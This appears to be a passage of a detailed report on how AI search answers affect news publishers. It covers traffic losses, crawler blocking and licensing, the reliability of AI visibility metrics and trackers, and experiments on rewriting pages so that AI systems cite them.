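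| Zhao and Berman | All visits to 30 news sites, relative to retail sites | Six months before and after August 2024 | −13% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Clicks on ordinary results when an AI Overview appears | Two weeks in early 2026 | −40% |

More recent estimates of total traffic look worse than Zhao and Berman's. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) uses Similarweb's figures to show that US visits to top news sites fell 30 percent, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. The comparison starts in the month of a presidential election, so it exaggerates the underlying decline.

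Zhao and Berman found no sign that publishers had stopped recruiting journalists. After November 2022, the average publisher's monthly number of advertisements for writers, editors and similar staff rose by about 7.6 relative to its number for other jobs, partly because editorial recruitment shrank more slowly than other recruitment after the pandemic.

Job advertisements also leave out layoffs. Business Insider, one of the 30 sites, cut 21 percent of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, according to the UCLA Anderson Review, a business school publication. AI Overviews did not exist for the first two of those three years, so they can explain only part of the fall.

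Large publishers had not flooded their sites with machine-written articles by the end of Zhao and Berman's study, though many people had expected them to. The Internet Archive's saved copies of these sites included slightly fewer new text pages each year and many more images. Zhao and Berman also counted the pieces of code that make up each page. Relative to retail sites, buttons, forms and other interactive parts increased by 68 percent, and advertising and tracking technology by 50 percent. The parts that mark articles and sections fell by 31 percent, though this result is statistically weaker.

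Zhao and Berman suggest that publishers added advertising to recover lost income. A site with fewer readers can try to earn more from each one, at the risk of driving some away. However, the comparison starts in November 2022, almost two years before traffic fell, so some of these changes may have come before the decline. The count is also crude because it treats scripts (small programs within a page) as advertising technology, though sites also use them for charts and comment sections.

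Zhao and Berman's code counts can't show whether an editor rewrote a headline or moved the answer into the first sentence. Much of the advice on generative engine optimization (GEO) is about such edits, so a publisher could follow it thoroughly without affecting the study's results.

### Blocking AI crawlers and selling access

In mid-2023, publishers began adding lines to their public robots.txt files that ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away. About 80 percent of the 30 sites Zhao and Berman studied blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. The share was below 60 percent in a wider group of 500 news sites and below 10 percent among top retailers. Retailers have less reason to object because they can still make a sale after an assistant describes their products, whereas publishers have to earn money from the text the assistant summarized.

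Blocking crawlers seemed to reduce publishers' traffic. Zhao and Berman compared sites that had blocked a crawler with sites that had not yet done so. Total visits fell by about 10 percent in the 12 weeks after a block, and the blockers had not been losing visitors beforehand. The researchers also assigned the publishers random blocking dates 50 times, and none of these trials showed as large an average fall. The estimated effect stayed negative over a longer period, but after about 20 weeks it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

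The fall in visits may reflect fewer crawlers rather than fewer readers, because SimilarWeb's totals can include automated visits and a crawler that obeys the block stops visiting. In the household browsing records, which cover only people, three methods gave estimated losses of 9 percent, 3 percent and half a percent, none of them distinguishable from zero.

A block also seems unlikely to have reduced a site's readership by a tenth so quickly. Zhao and Berman propose that AI answers stopped linking to the sites that introduced blocks, or stopped mentioning them, so fewer people were reminded to visit. But chatbots supplied less than 1 percent of publishers' pageviews even in early 2026, so losing every chatbot link in 2023 could not have had this effect. The second explanation would require many people to visit a newspaper because a chatbot had recently named it. A fall in automated visits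 seems more plausible. Chance variation may also have contributed, since only 25 sites in the main sample ever introduced a block.

The study also treats blocks on different OpenAI crawlers alike. OpenAI uses one crawler to collect training data, another for search, and a third to fetch a page when a ChatGPT user asks for it. A publisher can block the first and allow the other two, which keeps its articles out of future training data but still lets ChatGPT cite them. Abu-Fadel reported that Ezra Eeman of WAN-IFRA, a global association of news publishers, suggests instead that publishers protect their premium journalism and open the rest. Either approach relies on crawlers following robots.txt, which is only a request. Zhao and Berman cite research that found some AI crawlers rarely check it.

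When the 25 sites blocked AI crawlers, none of them changed its rules for Google's or Microsoft's search crawlers. They blocked companies that sent them few readers but continued to allow Google, which sent them many.

Some publishers sell AI companies access to their content. Axios signed a three-year agreement with OpenAI in January 2025 and cites it as one reason it is expanding its local newsletters to 43 areas by the end of 2026. *Axios publisher says SEO is 'not the answer anymore'* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) also reports that some publishers use tools from the internet company Cloudflare to restrict crawlers while they negotiate licences, and that Apple has discussed paying for news based on how often its assistant Siri uses it.

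Nicholas Johnston, the publisher of Axios, asked whether a news organization should want "a nickel every time they source you" or want the assistant to say its name. At a nickel each, a local site that assistants used 2,000 times a month would earn $100. Ten new subscribers paying $10 a month would bring in the same amount, so being named would earn the site more if more than one mention in 200 produced a subscriber. A site that sells only advertising would earn little from being named unless people clicked through to it.

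Eeman thinks a publisher could also use its citations in negotiations, by telling an AI company that it is cited in 80 percent of answers on some subject. This would give publishers a reason to maximize citations even when nobody clicks on them, provided they can count the citations accurately, which is difficult.

### Small edits and large reorganizations

Digital Content Next reports that publishers in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey expected their search traffic to keep falling, by more than 40 percent over the next three years. Yet the people it interviewed at Axios, Hearst Newspapers, Consumer Reports and Forbes described fairly modest changes to their search work. They were still doing search engine optimization (SEO) and had added some generative engine optimization (GEO).

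Interviews for the Reuters Institute's *Life after SEO* suggest why they were cautious. Eeman had seen "countless playbooks" for appearing in AI answers, and they contradicted one another. The sources that assistants cited most also kept changing, from Wikipedia to Reddit and YouTube. Jessie Willms of the Guardian did not consider GEO the first priority for a newsroom that hadn't done the basics of SEO. Shelby Blackley, who runs search at The Athletic, complained that the whole industry had very little data.

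Axios has gone further than most by having its staff ask AI assistants questions people are likely to ask and record how often its journalism appears in the answers. Publishers did something similar with Facebook's feed, but this is harder because an assistant can give different answers to the same question.

VandeHei believes that Axios does well because of its house style, Smart Brevity, which puts the most important point first and often uses bullet points. But Axios had already been writing this way for about ten years, so its style is not an adaptation to AI. Its agreement with OpenAI or its reputation could also explain its success, and VandeHei gives no figures that would separate them. He has a commercial interest in the explanation as well, since Axios is working with other companies to see whether they can get similar results. A client that pays for this advice is buying a theory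 about several systems that Axios cannot inspect either. (Whether rewriting in this way improves visibility is a question for experiments.)

Chartbeat advises publishers to balance breaking news with guides that stay useful for years. It found that AI chatbots sent home and garden sites 10.6 pageviews per article and health sites 8.6, but news sites only 4.8. By this reasoning, a local news site should publish fewer reports on council votes and more practical guides, such as how to make compost.

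The numbers don't support that very well. A guide can collect visitors for two years while a news story loses its readers in a day, so guides would score higher even if chatbots didn't favor them. Chartbeat also infers that news readers get their answer and leave, but pageviews per article don't measure how long anyone stayed. It describes the news figure as the lowest, although its own chart gives finance sites 3.9. A publisher that redirected its reporters on this basis would be making a large change because of a weak proxy, as some did in the pivot to video.

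Search editors are also losing control of some of what they used to optimize. In early 2026, Google tested AI-written headlines in search results. It replaced a headline from the technology news site The Verge, "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible", with "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Google called this a small experiment and said it had no plans to extend it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026). Google Discover had already adopted AI-written headlines, including one that said the US had reversed a ban on foreign drones when the article reported the opposite.

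These experiments make trial and error less useful. An editor who rewrites a headline and sees more clicks would normally credit the new wording, but readers may have seen a headline that Google wrote. Google runs tens of thousands of live experiments a year and does not tell each site which of its pages they affect. Blackley, who also co-founded a newsletter for journalists about search, said search editors were having "an identity crisis" because they now had to think about much more than Google. Some publishers were looking for readers on Reddit, and others were trying to get people to visit their sites directly.

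The largest changes are in how publishers earn money. The magazine company Condé Nast once got most of its visits from search and now gets 25 percent, according to PPC Land, but its revenue rose in 2025 thanks to subscriptions, events and licensing. Newsrooms that the Tow Center interviewed in 2019, after Facebook changed its feed, were already moving towards subscriptions and events, so publishers may have sped up an existing plan instead of making a new one in response to AI.

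Companies without such income have made more painful changes. Vox Media, which kept its writers during the pivot to video, began selling parts of its business in May 2026 because of the "decimation of search traffic", a phrase quoted in the UCLA Anderson Review. As with the earlier layoffs, a company has an interest in blaming a platform for cuts it might have made anyway. Other companies have diversified quickly, which suggests that search was not the only factor.

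So far, publishers' biggest reorganizations since AI answers arrived have mostly been attempts to depend less on search or to survive with fewer visitors. Their efforts to optimize for AI systems, such as testing questions and restructuring articles, are smaller and easier to reverse. During the pivot to video, by contrast, some publishers replaced their staff to produce what Facebook's feed favoured. One reason for the difference may be that publishers could expect a large audience on Facebook, while they get few visitors from AI systems.

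Small publishers have the least choice, since they have lost the largest share of their search traffic and have fewer other sources of income. Eeman thinks they could do well in AI answers about local subjects, which few other sites cover. A local news site may be the only source for a new council charge, and an assistant may well cite it, but a resident who only wanted to know the price will find it in the answer and won't need to visit the site.

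## How reliable the figures on visibility in AI answers are

An organization can now choose from about half a dozen figures to measure its visibility in AI answers. Some come from companies called trackers, which ask AI assistants made-up questions and count how often a client appears in the answers. These figures are often too noisy to show the modest changes clients hope to see. The AI companies' own figures are based on real users, but outsiders can check few of these figures, and Google overstated one of its main counts for almost a year.

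### What each figure counts

| Figure | Who produces it | From what | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions and clicks in AI features | Google | Its records of links shown and clicked | Answers that use a site without linking to it |
| Citations | Microsoft | Answers in Copilot, Bing and partners' products | Clicks, and which product cited the site |
| Mentions and clicks | OpenAI | ChatGPT conversations | Users' exact questions, rivals' figures |
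| Share of answers that name or cite a client | Trackers | Answers to invented questions | What real users asked and saw |
| Grounding events | Publishers and their analytics suppliers | Traffic from AI systems | Whether a reader saw the publisher's name |
| AI referral visits | The site itself | Its own logs and analytics | People who read the answer and didn't click |

Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced reports that showed only impressions, split by page, country, device and date. The reports reached sites worldwide on 31 August, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* (2026), and Google added clicks in December. Google has said that sites with too few AI impressions may get no report, which could exclude a small local news site.

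OpenAI followed in November with a trial version of Business Hub. *Businesses in ChatGPT Now Live* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that a verified business can see how often ChatGPT mentioned it, how many people clicked through to its website, and the common themes of the conversations that cited it. *ChatGPT builds mention and click charts for verified businesses* (Rijo, 2026), published just before the launch, relays an observer's description of the tool, which included neither users' questions nor any comparison with rivals, so a business could see its mentions fall without learning why.

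Rijo also pointed out that a mention differs from a citation. ChatGPT can name a shop without using its pages, and it can cite a newspaper in an answer about somebody else's product. A count of mentions would be of little use to a local news site if ChatGPT drew a whole answer from its reporting without naming it.

Click rates also depend on the unit counted. Rijo describes a confidential OpenAI report in which one publisher's most-shown page appeared in 185,000 conversations in a month and got 3,800 clicks, a rate of 2 percent. If the link had appeared twice in every conversation and OpenAI had counted each appearance, the rate would have been 1 percent for the same number of clicks.

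Microsoft's Bing report combines several products, including some from partners, and Practical Ecommerce notes that site owners can't separate them or find out who the partners are. The report also lists "grounding queries", which Search Engine Roundtable suggests are the shorter searches Copilot makes from a user's question rather than the user's own words. In *Inside Bing's New AI Performance Report*, the marketing agency Search Influence found so many near-duplicates among these queries that it estimated its own 19,717 citations came from perhaps 4,000 to 6,000 conversations. This is a rough guess, since the agency couldn't see the conversations. If a site's citations double, its owner can't tell whether twice as many people saw the site's name or Copilot started running twice as many searches per question.

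Publishers have their own measures, such as the grounding events that Sports Illustrated tracks. Digiday's *Ranking is out, visibility is in* defines these as occasions when an AI system uses a publisher's content to support or verify an answer. A site's logs can show that an AI company's program fetched a page, but not whether the model used the page.

Referral visits are easier to trust because the site records them itself. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* explains that ChatGPT labels the links in its search results so that analytics software can recognize the visits. But referral visits leave out every conversation in which the user doesn't click, and in the confidential report that was about 98 percent of the conversations that showed the page.

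### Google's year of inflated impressions

A logging error distorted the count of impressions in Search Console from 13 May 2025 to 27 April 2026, according to Google's *Data anomalies in Search Console*. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the count had been too high (PPC Land, 2026). As with Facebook, an outsider had noticed implausible numbers. The search consultant Brodie Clark found that unrelated businesses were all getting impressions in shopping results for the one-word search "product".

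Google did not correct the old figures or state in its notice how large the error was. The click counts were right, but the click-through rates were wrong because they are clicks divided by impressions. If a page got 40 clicks and its reported impressions fell from 2,000 to 1,000 when Google fixed the error, its click-through rate would have doubled from 2 to 4 percent. An editor who had rewritten the page that month might have wrongly concluded that fewer people were seeing it but that they liked it more.

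Since June 2025 the totals had included AI Mode, although Google did not say whether AI Mode impressions were among the inflated ones. The known errors in its separate AI figures were undercounts. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report in Search data bug* that Google lost some impressions in its AI report for Search from 13 August 2026. A site that had just adapted its pages for AI search would have seen a drop that looked like a failure of those changes.

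According to the software vendor PinMeTo (2026), Bing's report showed a misleading jump in many sites' citations on 1 June 2026, and Microsoft explained a month later that it had been filling in missing data.

Facebook is therefore no longer the only one of these companies known to have overstated such a figure. Advertisers accused Facebook of hiding its error for months. Google published a notice within about two weeks of the strangest numbers, though it had missed the problem for more than ten months before that. Sites could also still rely on Google's click counts, while Facebook's publishers had no second record of how long people watched.

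### How a tracker arrives at a percentage

Trackers sell data that the platforms withhold, linking particular questions to particular answers and showing rivals' results for comparison. Dageno AI, which sells such a service, describes the routine as fixing a list of questions, collecting the answers under controlled conditions, classifying each one, and repeating the process on a schedule.

Trackers report results under several names, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) defines three: citation count, citation share and prevalence. Suppose a tracker collects ten answers containing 50 citations in total. One answer cites the local news site four times and another cites it once. The site's citation count is 5, its citation share is 5/50, or 10 percent, and its prevalence is 2/10, or 20 percent. A site can double its citation share without appearing in more answers.

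Prevalence is the simplest to check for sampling error. If a site's true rate is p and the tracker asks n independent questions, then 95 percent of measurements should fall within roughly this distance of the truth:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a site's true rate is 30 percent and the tracker asks 20 questions, the margin of error is 20 percentage points, so the tracker could easily report anything from 10 to 50 percent. Even if nothing changes, the site has a 23 percent chance of scoring 40 percent or more next month. An editor who has just moved the answers to the top of every article would probably attribute that score to the move. To detect a real rise from 30 to 40 percent four times out of five, the tracker would need about 350 questions before the change and another 350 after it.

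Asking the same 20 questions eight times each is less informative than asking 160 different questions. Treating the 160 answers as independent would give a margin of error of 7 points, but an assistant might always cite the site for 6 of the questions and never for the other 14. The repeats would then add no information about other questions people might ask. They do help show whether the site's citation rate on those same 20 questions has changed.

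Larger samples can mislead as well. In an example from Sielinski, who works for IQRush, a company in this business, 200 questions about running gear gave the review site Tom's Guide 9.5 percent of the citations (95 percent confidence interval about 5.5 to 12.5) and Runner's World 6 percent (about 4 to 8). Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant, but if these shares are independent, the gap of 3.5 points has a margin of error of about 4. Sielinski is therefore right that a marketing department shouldn't move its budget because of it.

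### How much the answers vary

All of this matters more because assistants give different answers to the same question. Rand Fishkin of the research firm SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, a tracking company, had 600 volunteers put 12 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports 2,961 runs in total. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* puts the chance of getting the same list of brands twice at below 1 in 100, and the chance of getting it in the same order at closer to 1 in 1,000.

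An exact match is a strict test, since two ten-item lists that differ by one brand count as different lists. The share of answers that included a given brand was steadier, and some brands appeared in 60 to 90 percent of answers. Fishkin and O'Donnell concluded that this share may be worth tracking but that a brand's position in the list is not. O'Donnell's company has an interest in the share being worth tracking.

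The second half looks too strong. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times from each of two countries, and collected 60,000 answers within four days. Two answers to the same question named the same item first 68 percent of the time. In seven out of ten cases, one item led the runner-up by at least 40 points, and eight runs were almost always enough to identify it. When the top two items were within 10 points of each other, eight runs were enough to identify the leader only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60 percent of the time. Position can therefore be measured reliably for some questions but not for others. SparkToro asked for recommendations of brands and products, while Busch-Geertsema and colleagues also asked factual questions, which probably explains some of the difference in results.

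For a publisher, the sources an answer cites matter more than the brands it names. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) tracked how four AI services answered 32 Swiss consumer questions over about six weeks. They compared the sources cited on consecutive days using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sources two answers share by the number of distinct sources across both. The index averaged between 0.34 and 0.42, depending on the subject. Their conclusion that about 65 percent of sources change overnight overstates the turnover. If two answers each cite ten sites and share five, the index is 5/15, or 0.33, although only half of the first day's sources have been replaced.

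Repeating questions within 24 hours gave about the same index, 0.32 to 0.43, so most of the apparent day-to-day change was probably chance variation between runs. When a publisher checks its citations every morning and sees a drop, the cause will usually be this chance variation.

Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven runs per question per day for brands and eight for sources. That seems too few for a brand that appears in 30 percent of answers, because eight independent runs leave a margin of error of 32 percentage points. They estimate 12 points for brands, probably in part because they drew their samples from a pool of only ten runs, and any eight of those give nearly the same result as all ten.

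Some variation is slower. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an audit of 4,706 searches in which the pages behind Google's AI Overviews overlapped by only 18 percent across two months, compared with 45 percent for ordinary results. Search rankings also change, but a site could usually rely on a past ranking for longer.

### Errors that more runs do not remove

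Running a tracker's questions more times makes its figure more precise, but it doesn't help if those questions differ from the ones people actually ask. If an assistant cites the news site in 60 percent of answers to the tracker's questions and 30 percent of answers to residents' questions, a million runs will still give a figure very close to 60 percent. Trackers have to come up with their own questions because the AI companies don't release the ones users ask. Sielinski had ChatGPT write them, and Schulte and colleagues took theirs from the "People Also Ask" box in Google's results.

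Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that answers to questions they had written themselves were more stable than answers to questions from existing collections, which included real chats. A tracker's panel may therefore make the assistants look more consistent than they are. But when SparkToro collected people's own wording for a request about headphones, Bose, Sony, Apple and Sennheiser kept coming up in the answers, though hardly any two versions of the request were alike. The survey cites research in which small changes of wording altered the sources in AI Overviews more than those in ordinary search results. Rewording seems to affect famous brands less than sources, so a headphone maker can probably trust its tracker more than a local newspaper can.

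Busch-Geertsema and colleagues sent every question without logging in, so their results also don't show how much personalization would change the answers for a user with an account and a chat history. An average over several assistants can also hide large differences between them. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala, a buffalo race, first every time, while Perplexity never mentioned it.

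A site's visibility figure can also change because the assistant has changed. In August 2026 the tracker Promptwatch reported that ChatGPT seemed to be using Reddit far less in its searches. The programmer Willison (2026) looked for a new instruction that would explain this and couldn't find one. If Reddit had supplied 20 of every 100 citations and nothing replaced those 20, the share of a news site that supplied 8 would have risen from 8 to 10 percent without the site doing anything.

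These errors are more like Facebook's than sampling noise is. Noise leads one publisher towards video and another towards recipes, so some of the mistakes cancel out across an industry. The Facebook average pushed everyone in the same direction. A popular tracker with an unrepresentative set of questions could do the same if hundreds of clients rewrote their pages to suit it.

Citations can also be the wrong thing to count. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that ChatGPT answers with the same search query and the same cited sites still differed in what they listed and in what order. A company may gain citations without moving up the list of recommendations.

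### What publishers ask for and what outsiders can check

In The Media Copilot's *What publishers should get from AI besides money* (2026), Jaime Schultheis of the data company Bombora argued that publishers should get more than licensing money from AI companies. Schultheis wants the companies to report how often they cite a publisher, what further research a citation leads to and, ideally, whether it leads to a purchase. According to Rijo, the consultant Glenn Gabe asked in a 2025 essay for a count of every answer that refers to or quotes a site's content.

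The first request is modest, and the platforms now meet part of it. To follow people to a purchase, AI companies would have to track what users do after they read an answer, which many users would object to. Even a willing company could find Gabe's count hard to produce, because links don't reliably show what an answer drew on.

Platforms argue against fuller disclosure on grounds of privacy and manipulation. The privacy argument is stronger for ChatGPT than for Google, because people may describe an illness or a divorce to ChatGPT at length. A small clinic mentioned three times a month might recognize a patient from the questions. The manipulation argument is that a site that could see the result for every question would learn much of the ranking rule even if no one published it, much as companies could test their reports on BERT. Neither argument justifies withholding plain totals or leaving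 the definition of a "mention" vague.

Regulators have begun to require some disclosure. Under the UK rules for publishers, Google has to report on its compliance every six months during the first year, and it has until March 2027 to let publishers keep individual pages out of its AI features. A publisher could then keep a random half of its articles out of those features and compare visits to the two halves, which would measure the value of being cited better than any impression count.

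Other jurisdictions wrote their rules before AI search was widespread. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 requires designated platforms to give businesses access to the data they generate by using the platform. Australia's news bargaining code of 2021 requires 14 days' notice of changes likely to significantly affect news sites' traffic, but only from platforms that the government designates.

None of these rules lets a publisher recalculate an AI company's figures, but an independent auditor could. Facebook agreed to an audit for its advertisers, but they were paying customers, and a business that ChatGPT mentions for free has less leverage. Such a business can compare OpenAI's count of clicks with the labelled visits in its own analytics, and a large mismatch would be worth reporting, but it has no data of its own for checking the count of mentions.

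## Experiments on rewriting content so that AI systems cite it

A publisher that rewrites an article and then watches its citations can't easily separate the effect of the rewriting from ordinary variation in the answers. Researchers address this problem by giving a model the same question and sources twice, changing one page in between. Their experiments show that rewriting can increase how much a model uses a page it has already been given, but the gains vary widely between models. Some of the edits that produce these gains also make a page harder to find.

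### Where the 40 percent comes from

Marketers often promise that GEO can raise a site's visibility by up to 40 percent. The figure comes from *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that named the field. For each question, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write an answer with citations from the text of Google's top five results. They then had an LLM edit one of the five pages, chosen at random, and asked for a new answer with the other four pages unchanged.

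Their main measure is the share of the answer that cites a source, with early sentences counting for more:

visibility = Σ (words in sentence × e^(−position ÷ number of sentences)) ÷ words in the whole answer

Each source's score is a sum over the sentences that cite it. In a five-sentence answer, the first sentence counts 2.2 times as much as a last sentence of the same length. Aggarwal and colleagues then scaled the five sources' scores to add up to 100.

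An unedited page scored 19.3 on average. Adding quotations raised the score by 41 percent, to 27.2. Ignoring position, that increase would give the site about 54 words of a 200-word answer instead of 39. Adding statistics raised the score to 25.2, making the prose smoother raised it to 24.7, and adding references to other sources raised it to 24.6. A more authoritative tone helped only slightly, and repeating keywords from the question lowered the score to 17.7. The experiment did not measure whether readers would click through to the site.

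Aggarwal and colleagues also tried some of the edits on Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, where adding quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* notes that they uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them.

The edits did not have to be true. In one of the paper's examples, the LLM added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to an article about robots and work. Aggarwal and colleagues describe their examples as adding no substantial new information, but this made-up statistic does. A news site that used this method without checking the edits would publish errors.

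### The same edits under a different measure

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of these edits on six kinds of content: shop products, video games, books, general web pages, news and debates. It measured how early the answer cited a page, so a page that moved from fourth to third gained one place.

With GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, only three of 54 combinations of edit and content produced a statistically significant gain. The largest was 0.36 places, from adding a short summary at the top of product pages. Of those pages, 61 percent did not move, 26 percent moved up and 13 percent moved down. No edit significantly helped news, and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, no edit significantly helped any kind of content. Adding statistics moved debate pages down 0.80 places, more than any edit moved pages up, but the significance test could detect only improvements,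 so it could not flag this drop.

The order in which the model received the pages mattered far more than edits to their text. Putting a product page first moved it up 2.77 places in the answer, nearly eight times as much as the best edit, and putting a news article first moved it up 0.70 places. Puerto and colleagues conclude that ordinary search optimization, which affects that order, remains essential.

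They attribute the conflict with Aggarwal and colleagues to the choice of measure, arguing that the earlier gains fade once position counts. But the earlier results don't show this, since quotations raised the plain word share from 19.5 to 27.8 and the position-adjusted share by almost as much. The two measures can disagree for another reason. If an answer cites the local news site second both times, but uses two of its sentences instead of one, the site's share doubles while its position stays the same.

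### Why a gain can vanish when everyone adopts it

Puerto and colleagues also increased the number of competing pages with the same edit. The average gain for these pages shrank steadily and approached zero when all the competing pages had it.

If all ten products in a ranking make the same edit, their average change in rank is zero, however persuasive the edit is. Ten products fill ten places, so when one moves up three places, others have to move down a combined three places. Shares of an answer work the same way because they always add up to 100%.

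Aggarwal and colleagues found that smoothing the prose of a single page raised its visibility by 28 percent. When they did the same to all five sources at once, no source's visibility rose or fell by more than about 5 percent.

Some pages can still gain at others' expense. When all five sources added references, the page that Google ranked fifth gained 115 percent and the top page lost 30 percent. Aggarwal and colleagues see this as good news for small sites, which tend to rank lower. But the gain may not be larger than the loss in absolute terms. If the top page started with 40 points and the fifth with 10, each would change by about 12 points. The page that gained may also be a worse one, which could be why it ranked fifth.

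Suppose five local news sites each pay £300 a month for rewriting and end up with the shares they had before. Together they have spent £1,500 a month on nothing, but a site that stops alone may lose ground to the other four. Their readers benefit only if the edits improved the articles. (Simulations of many publishers adapting repeatedly take this further.)

### Learning what a model prefers

Aggarwal and colleagues devised their edits themselves. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoGEO, a system that derives edits from a model's behaviour. For each of thousands of questions, an LLM explains the difference between the source that the answer used most and the one it used least. LLMs then condense these explanations into a list of rules, such as covering every key aspect of a topic, and rewrite pages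 to follow them.

On a set of research questions, this raised a page's share of answers by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 20.2 to 43.8 percent, compared with 27.8 percent for the best of the older edits. The average share of the other four sources fell from about 20 to 14 percent.

Wu and colleagues also reran the older edits on Aggarwal and colleagues' questions, using Gemini to write the answers and a different collection of web pages as sources. Quotations raised visibility by 19 percent instead of 41, and statistics by only 2 percent instead of 31. The measure was essentially the same, so much of the original gain must have come from the model and the pages. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *AgenticGEO* that nine fixed ways of rewriting all failed on nearly half of their test cases, so even a publisher that picked the best edit for each page would often fail. They report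 average gains of 46.4 percent for a system that chooses a different strategy for each page.

Wu and colleagues say that AutoGEO raises visibility without making the answers less useful. Their scores for clarity, insight and faithfulness to sources mostly support this for Gemini. For Claude 3 Haiku, however, precision, which is part of the faithfulness check, fell from 96.5 to 85.0 on the research questions. It also fell on a second set of questions but rose on a third, about shopping. The scores also don't measure variety. An answer that takes nearly half its text from one site can be clear and accurate but still give readers less information from the other four.

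The rules for Gemini, GPT and Claude overlapped by 79 to 84 percent on the same questions. The rules for research questions and those for shopping questions overlapped by only 35 percent, partly because shopping answers favoured step-by-step instructions. A publisher may therefore need to adapt more to its subject than to each assistant.

### Whether a rewritten page is still found

Unlike the previous experiments, SAGEO Arena, the research copy of an AI search system described earlier, allows an edited page to drop out of the model's sources. Kim and colleagues chose pages that had reached the answering model, edited them, put them back into the document collection and ran the same searches again.

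Rewriting the body text usually made pages less likely to be retrieved and cited. Before the edits, 58 percent of the pages were among the top 20 in retrieval, and the model cited 50 percent. On average, the edits lowered these figures to 53 and 47 percent. AutoGEO did worst, with 37 percent in the top 20 and 39 percent cited. It made pages much longer, which diluted the words that people search for. Other edits replaced such words, for example by changing "eating" to "alimentary routines".

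The results at the reordering stage look worse than they are because Kim and colleagues tested only pages that were already in the top ten. The share of these pages in the top ten started at 100 percent, so edits could lower it but not raise it. They did not test pages in eleventh place, some of which an edit might have lifted into the top ten.

Only 58 percent of the pages AutoGEO rewrote stayed in the top ten, and the model could cite only those. Since it cited 39 percent of all the rewritten pages, it must have cited about two-thirds of those that stayed, compared with half of the pages before rewriting. The pages that stayed may have been better to begin with. Still, the numbers are consistent with both studies if AutoGEO makes a page less likely to reach the model but more likely to be cited when it does.

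How much rewriting hurts a page's chance of being retrieved depends on the retriever. Kim and colleagues' main system matches words. When they switched to one that compares meanings, the share of pages in the top 20 fell from 68 percent before AutoGEO rewrote them to 66 percent after.

*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) suggests that commercial systems are closer to this second kind. It found that they match rewritten versions of the user's question by meaning and almost never return the pages that Google or Bing would. If so, the heavy losses under word matching probably overstate the risk to a publisher.

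Editing only the title, page summary, headings and machine-readable labels worked better in Kim and colleagues' main system. It raised the share of pages in the top 20 from 58 to 71 percent and the share cited from 50 to 52 percent. One edit changed the vague title "Panel Clarifies Advice" to "IOM Panel Clarifies Vitamin D Guidance", which would help a human reader too. A method that Kim and colleagues designed to suit every stage raised the share cited to 58 percent. It also puts the main claim first, as the local news site might by moving "£50 a year, from April" to the top.

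*What Drives AI Citations?* found less evidence that page features matter. It compared pages within the same website, because a well-known site may have both tidy summary boxes and a reputation that earns citations. In this comparison, the practices that GEO advisers commonly recommend, such as lists of questions and answers, machine-readable labels and author details, no longer seemed to make a difference, but matching the questions people ask did. Although the study was observational, its results are consistent with the experimental finding that relevance matters more than presentation.

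### Rewritten pages on the live web

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, tested newer assistants on real web pages. They invented 80 brands and published six versions of a product for each, all with the same specifications. One version used plain template text, and each of the other five used a different GEO method. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok then had to open the six pages and rank them.

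A method called CORE, which repeatedly revises a page based on how a model ranks it, did far better than the rest. The CORE version came first for 76 percent of brands on ChatGPT, 68 percent on Grok and 66 percent on Gemini, compared with 17 percent expected by chance. The plain version came first for 10 percent or less.

A shop can't use these numbers to predict its own results. The researchers supplied the addresses, so the assistants did not have to find the pages among millions of others. The final rounds of CORE's revision also used ChatGPT's rankings of the same products, so CORE had already been adjusted to the test. Every method also rewrote seven customer reviews along with the description, and a seller could not honestly rewrite customers' reviews.

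The assistants also disagreed about individual brands, with any two choosing the same winner for only 49 to 66 percent of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same text directly, ranked CORE's version last on average and ranked the plain version first for 45 percent of brands.

Some of the variation is hard to explain. With equal prices and shuffled links, Gemini put CORE first for 82.5 percent of brands, but for only 24 and 29 percent when the link order was fixed with CORE at one end or the other. Shuffling puts CORE at an end about a third of the time, so even if it had always won from the middle, it would be expected to come first for only about 75 percent of brands. Gemini may have behaved differently between runs.

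Yuan and colleagues' AgenticGEO made large gains in the laboratory, but on ChatGPT it produced the winning version for only 4 percent of brands. On average, its version still ranked above the unedited one. Beating an unedited page is easier than beating four other optimized pages, and shops may increasingly have to compete against optimized pages.

Kong and colleagues also checked whether the product specifications supported the numbers in the rewritten descriptions. All 80 descriptions with added statistics contained unsupported numbers, such as an invented "18% improvement in heat retention". Only one of CORE's 80 descriptions did, but the check did not cover the reviews or claims without numbers.

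The table shows how differently the main experiments define success:

| Experiment | Who chose | What counted as success | Could the page drop out? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | A larger share of the answer | No | 19.3 to 27.2 with quotations |
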